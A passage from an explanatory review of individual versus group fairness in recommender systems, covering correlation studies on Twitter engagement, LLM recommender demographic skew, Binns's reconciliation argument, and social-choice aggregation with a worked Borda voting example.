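Ghosh and colleagues suggest that correlations may be higher for pairs of attributes because the inequality measures pick up differences between groups that fairness research rarely considers. But pairs of attributes also produce smaller groups, whose averages depend more on individual authors, so some increase is likely even if the labels were arbitrary. Shuffling the labels among the authors and recalculating the correlation would show how much of the 0.78 could be due to this effect.

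The significance test also has a weakness, because it compares the real correlation with those obtained by shuffling the days, which treats each day as unrelated to the one before. Engagement on Twitter probably has trends and busy weeks, and two series with trends can look significantly correlated by chance. Shuffling whole blocks of days would be safer.

Ghosh and colleagues also infer from the politics result that tuning the system to reduce inequality would not significantly affect political groups. The data don't support that inference, because a correlation may exist even if it isn't statistically significant, and most of the pairs that include political affiliation had a significant correlation.

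The more basic problem is that a correlation between days can't show what happens when a company changes its algorithm. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and call for A/B tests. A company could give some users a version of the algorithm that produces a lower Gini index and check whether gaps between groups shrink, but it would need the sensitive attributes of at least a sample of its users.

In *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms*, Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2022) simulated social networks and ranked their members with PageRank, an algorithm that favours well-connected accounts, and with Twitter's method for suggesting whom to follow. Inequality between individuals was positively correlated with inequity between groups. In their model, popular accounts attract more followers and people tend to connect with others like themselves, so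 the correlation may depend on how strong these tendencies are.

Newer systems may also behave differently from the Twitter of 2021. Its successor, X, has begun to use the language model Grok in its recommendations. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three language models repeatedly choose 10 of 100 posts, drawn from a pool written by 1,000 survey respondents with known demographics. Even when the models saw only the text, they favoured posts by older authors on average. The skew by age was 11.5 percentage points when the prompt asked for controversial posts and 1.7 points in the opposite direction when it asked for popular ones. If a change of prompt can reverse which group benefits, a correlation measured under an older system is a poor guide to newer ones.

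### From authors to readers

All this evidence is about people who receive attention, while user fairness is about people who receive recommendations. A system can be fair to the second and very unfair to the first, for example if every reader gets an excellent list of posts but all the posts are by the same few authors.

Engagement and P@10 also differ in range. An author's engagement has no upper limit, so one viral post can change a group's average, whereas a reader's P@10 can't exceed 1. Studies of readers therefore avoid the main problem with the Twitter correlations, but for the same reason those correlations are weak evidence about readers.

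The closest evidence for readers comes from *Stairway to Fairness*, which found that no individual measure consistently ranked the eight runs in the same order as a group measure. Rankings by the individual Gini and Atkinson indices agreed most with rankings by the coefficient of variation across groups, with a Kendall's tau between 0.64 and 0.79. However, by the Gini index, the same run was always fairest for both individuals and intersectional groups. This was also true of the Atkinson index, but not of the standard deviation. Rampisela and colleagues conclude that when attributes are missing, either index can estimate which model is fairest for groups.

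A simpler explanation for the agreement is that the group and individual indices both divide by average effectiveness, so both favour effective recommenders. In the published results, the run with the lowest Gini index on each dataset also had the highest average NDCG, or tied for it. A developer could have picked the same three runs from the averages alone. On MovieLens 1M, the differences between groups were also no larger than chance would produce, so the agreement there does not concern a real gap between groups.

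### Are the two kinds of fairness in conflict?

If reducing inequality between individuals doesn't reliably reduce inequality between groups, a developer may have to choose which to prioritize. Many technical papers assume a trade-off between individual and group fairness, but Binns argues that the two don't conflict in principle (*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, 2020).

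Binns opens with an employer whose model favours men. The employer corrects it, and a rejected man then complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. Binns argues that whether the correction was unfair to him depends on what counts as similar. Suppose applicants to a college from one group face obstacles that lower their admissions test scores by 100 points. Then an applicant from that group with 1,500 points is similar to one from another group with 1,600, and treating them alike satisfies individual fairness and also helps the first group.

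He concludes that the real disagreement is about why groups differ, and that each view has both an individual and a group version.

| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people on their unadjusted scores | Equal calibration: a predicted 70% chance of success is right 70% of the time in every group |
| Unjust structures | Adjust scores for the group's disadvantage, then compare | Equal rates of acceptance |

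Two measures are compatible if they are in the same row and conflict otherwise, even if both are group measures. Binns accepts that agreeing on which row applies is difficult, both empirically and politically, and that people may reasonably deny the decision-maker's right to choose.

When a job board finds that women get worse recommendations because their records are shorter, asking why the records are shorter is more useful than debating individual versus group fairness. If they are shorter because women left after the board kept showing them unsuitable jobs, the board should not use the short records to excuse the worse recommendations.

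But the argument does not fully remove the conflict. Adding 100 points to everyone in a group gives too much to members who faced few obstacles and too little to those who faced many. An applicant outside the group who faced the same obstacles gets nothing. Those who get too little or nothing have a complaint about how they are treated as individuals, even if everyone agrees that the group's disadvantage is unjust. A finer adjustment would help, but it needs more information about each person.

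Binns's argument offers little help when sensitive attributes are missing. He reconciles individual and group fairness by adjusting similarity for group membership, which requires data on users' groups. A measure without that data has to rely on unadjusted records, which in his table amounts to assuming that differences between groups result from personal choice.

### Giving each kind of fairness a vote

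Some researchers build both aims into one system and let them compete. SCRUF-D, an architecture from a group that includes Aird and Burke, treats fairness as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to combine many preferences into one decision. It represents each fairness concern as an agent, a small program that ranks the candidate items by its own standard. These agents vote alongside the ordinary recommender to produce the final list, as *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) explains.

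Borda, one of the voting rules, gives an item more points the higher a voter ranks it. Suppose a music service must rank four songs, W, X, Y and Z. X and Z are by women, and Y is by the artist the service has recommended least.

| Voter | Ranking | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | W, X, Y, Z | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Group agent (more women) | X, Z, W, Y | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Individual agent (neglected artists) | Y, X, Z, W | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
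| **Total** | | **4** | **7** | **4** | **3** |

X comes first because all three voters find it acceptable, although the recommender alone would have chosen W. The designers can add another kind of fairness by adding a voter, without expressing every aim in the same formula.

*Integrating Individual and Group Fairness for Recommender Systems through Social Choice* (Aird, Stefancova et al., 2025) extends the social choice approach from group fairness to individual fairness, and reports that a system can pursue both at once on several datasets. But individual fairness was correlated with group fairness for some groups and anti-correlated for others, so treating individuals more equally came with worse results for the latter.

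Their individual and group fairness both concern the providers of items. Providers compete for places on a list, so a vote can move exposure from one artist to another. Users don't compete in this way. To improve recommendations for badly served users, an agent would have to rank the songs each of them would like best, which the recommender was already trying to do. Voting doesn't add the missing information about their tastes, and an agent acting for women would still need to know which users are women.
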